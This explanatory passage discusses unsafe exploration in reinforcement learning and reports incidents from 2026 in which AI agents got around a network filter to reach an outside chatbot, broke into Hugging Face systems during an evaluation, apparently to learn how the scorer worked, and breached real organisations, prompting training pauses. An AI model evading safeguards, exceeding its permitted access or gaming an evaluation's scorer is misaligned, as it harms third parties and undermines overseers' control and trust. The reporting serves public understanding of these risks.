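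Engineers can often deal with this by forbidding particular actions. A helicopter learning to fly can have a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues think this works if there are only a few ways to fail and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. Their other suggestions include simulators, demonstrations by experts and exploration within a region known to be safe. They also consider asking a person to approve risky actions, but warn that an agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to check.

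By 2026 the leading AI companies were training agents that could use computers and networks, and some of these agents acted outside the environments intended for them. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that in August it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment and had delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that in September the company stopped another training run after an agent got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

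Not all of these acts were exploration. Amodei and colleagues distinguish unsafe exploration from *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, happened during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were searching for information, but this is closer to reward hacking than to trying an action to see what it does. In other cases, which Anthropic disclosed in July, its models breached real organisations because the evaluations were set up wrongly.

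Pausing training stops the slow loop and any new exploration that training would have caused. But a policy that has already learned to get around restrictions can still do so whenever somebody runs it. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations and other uses of its most capable models with tools.
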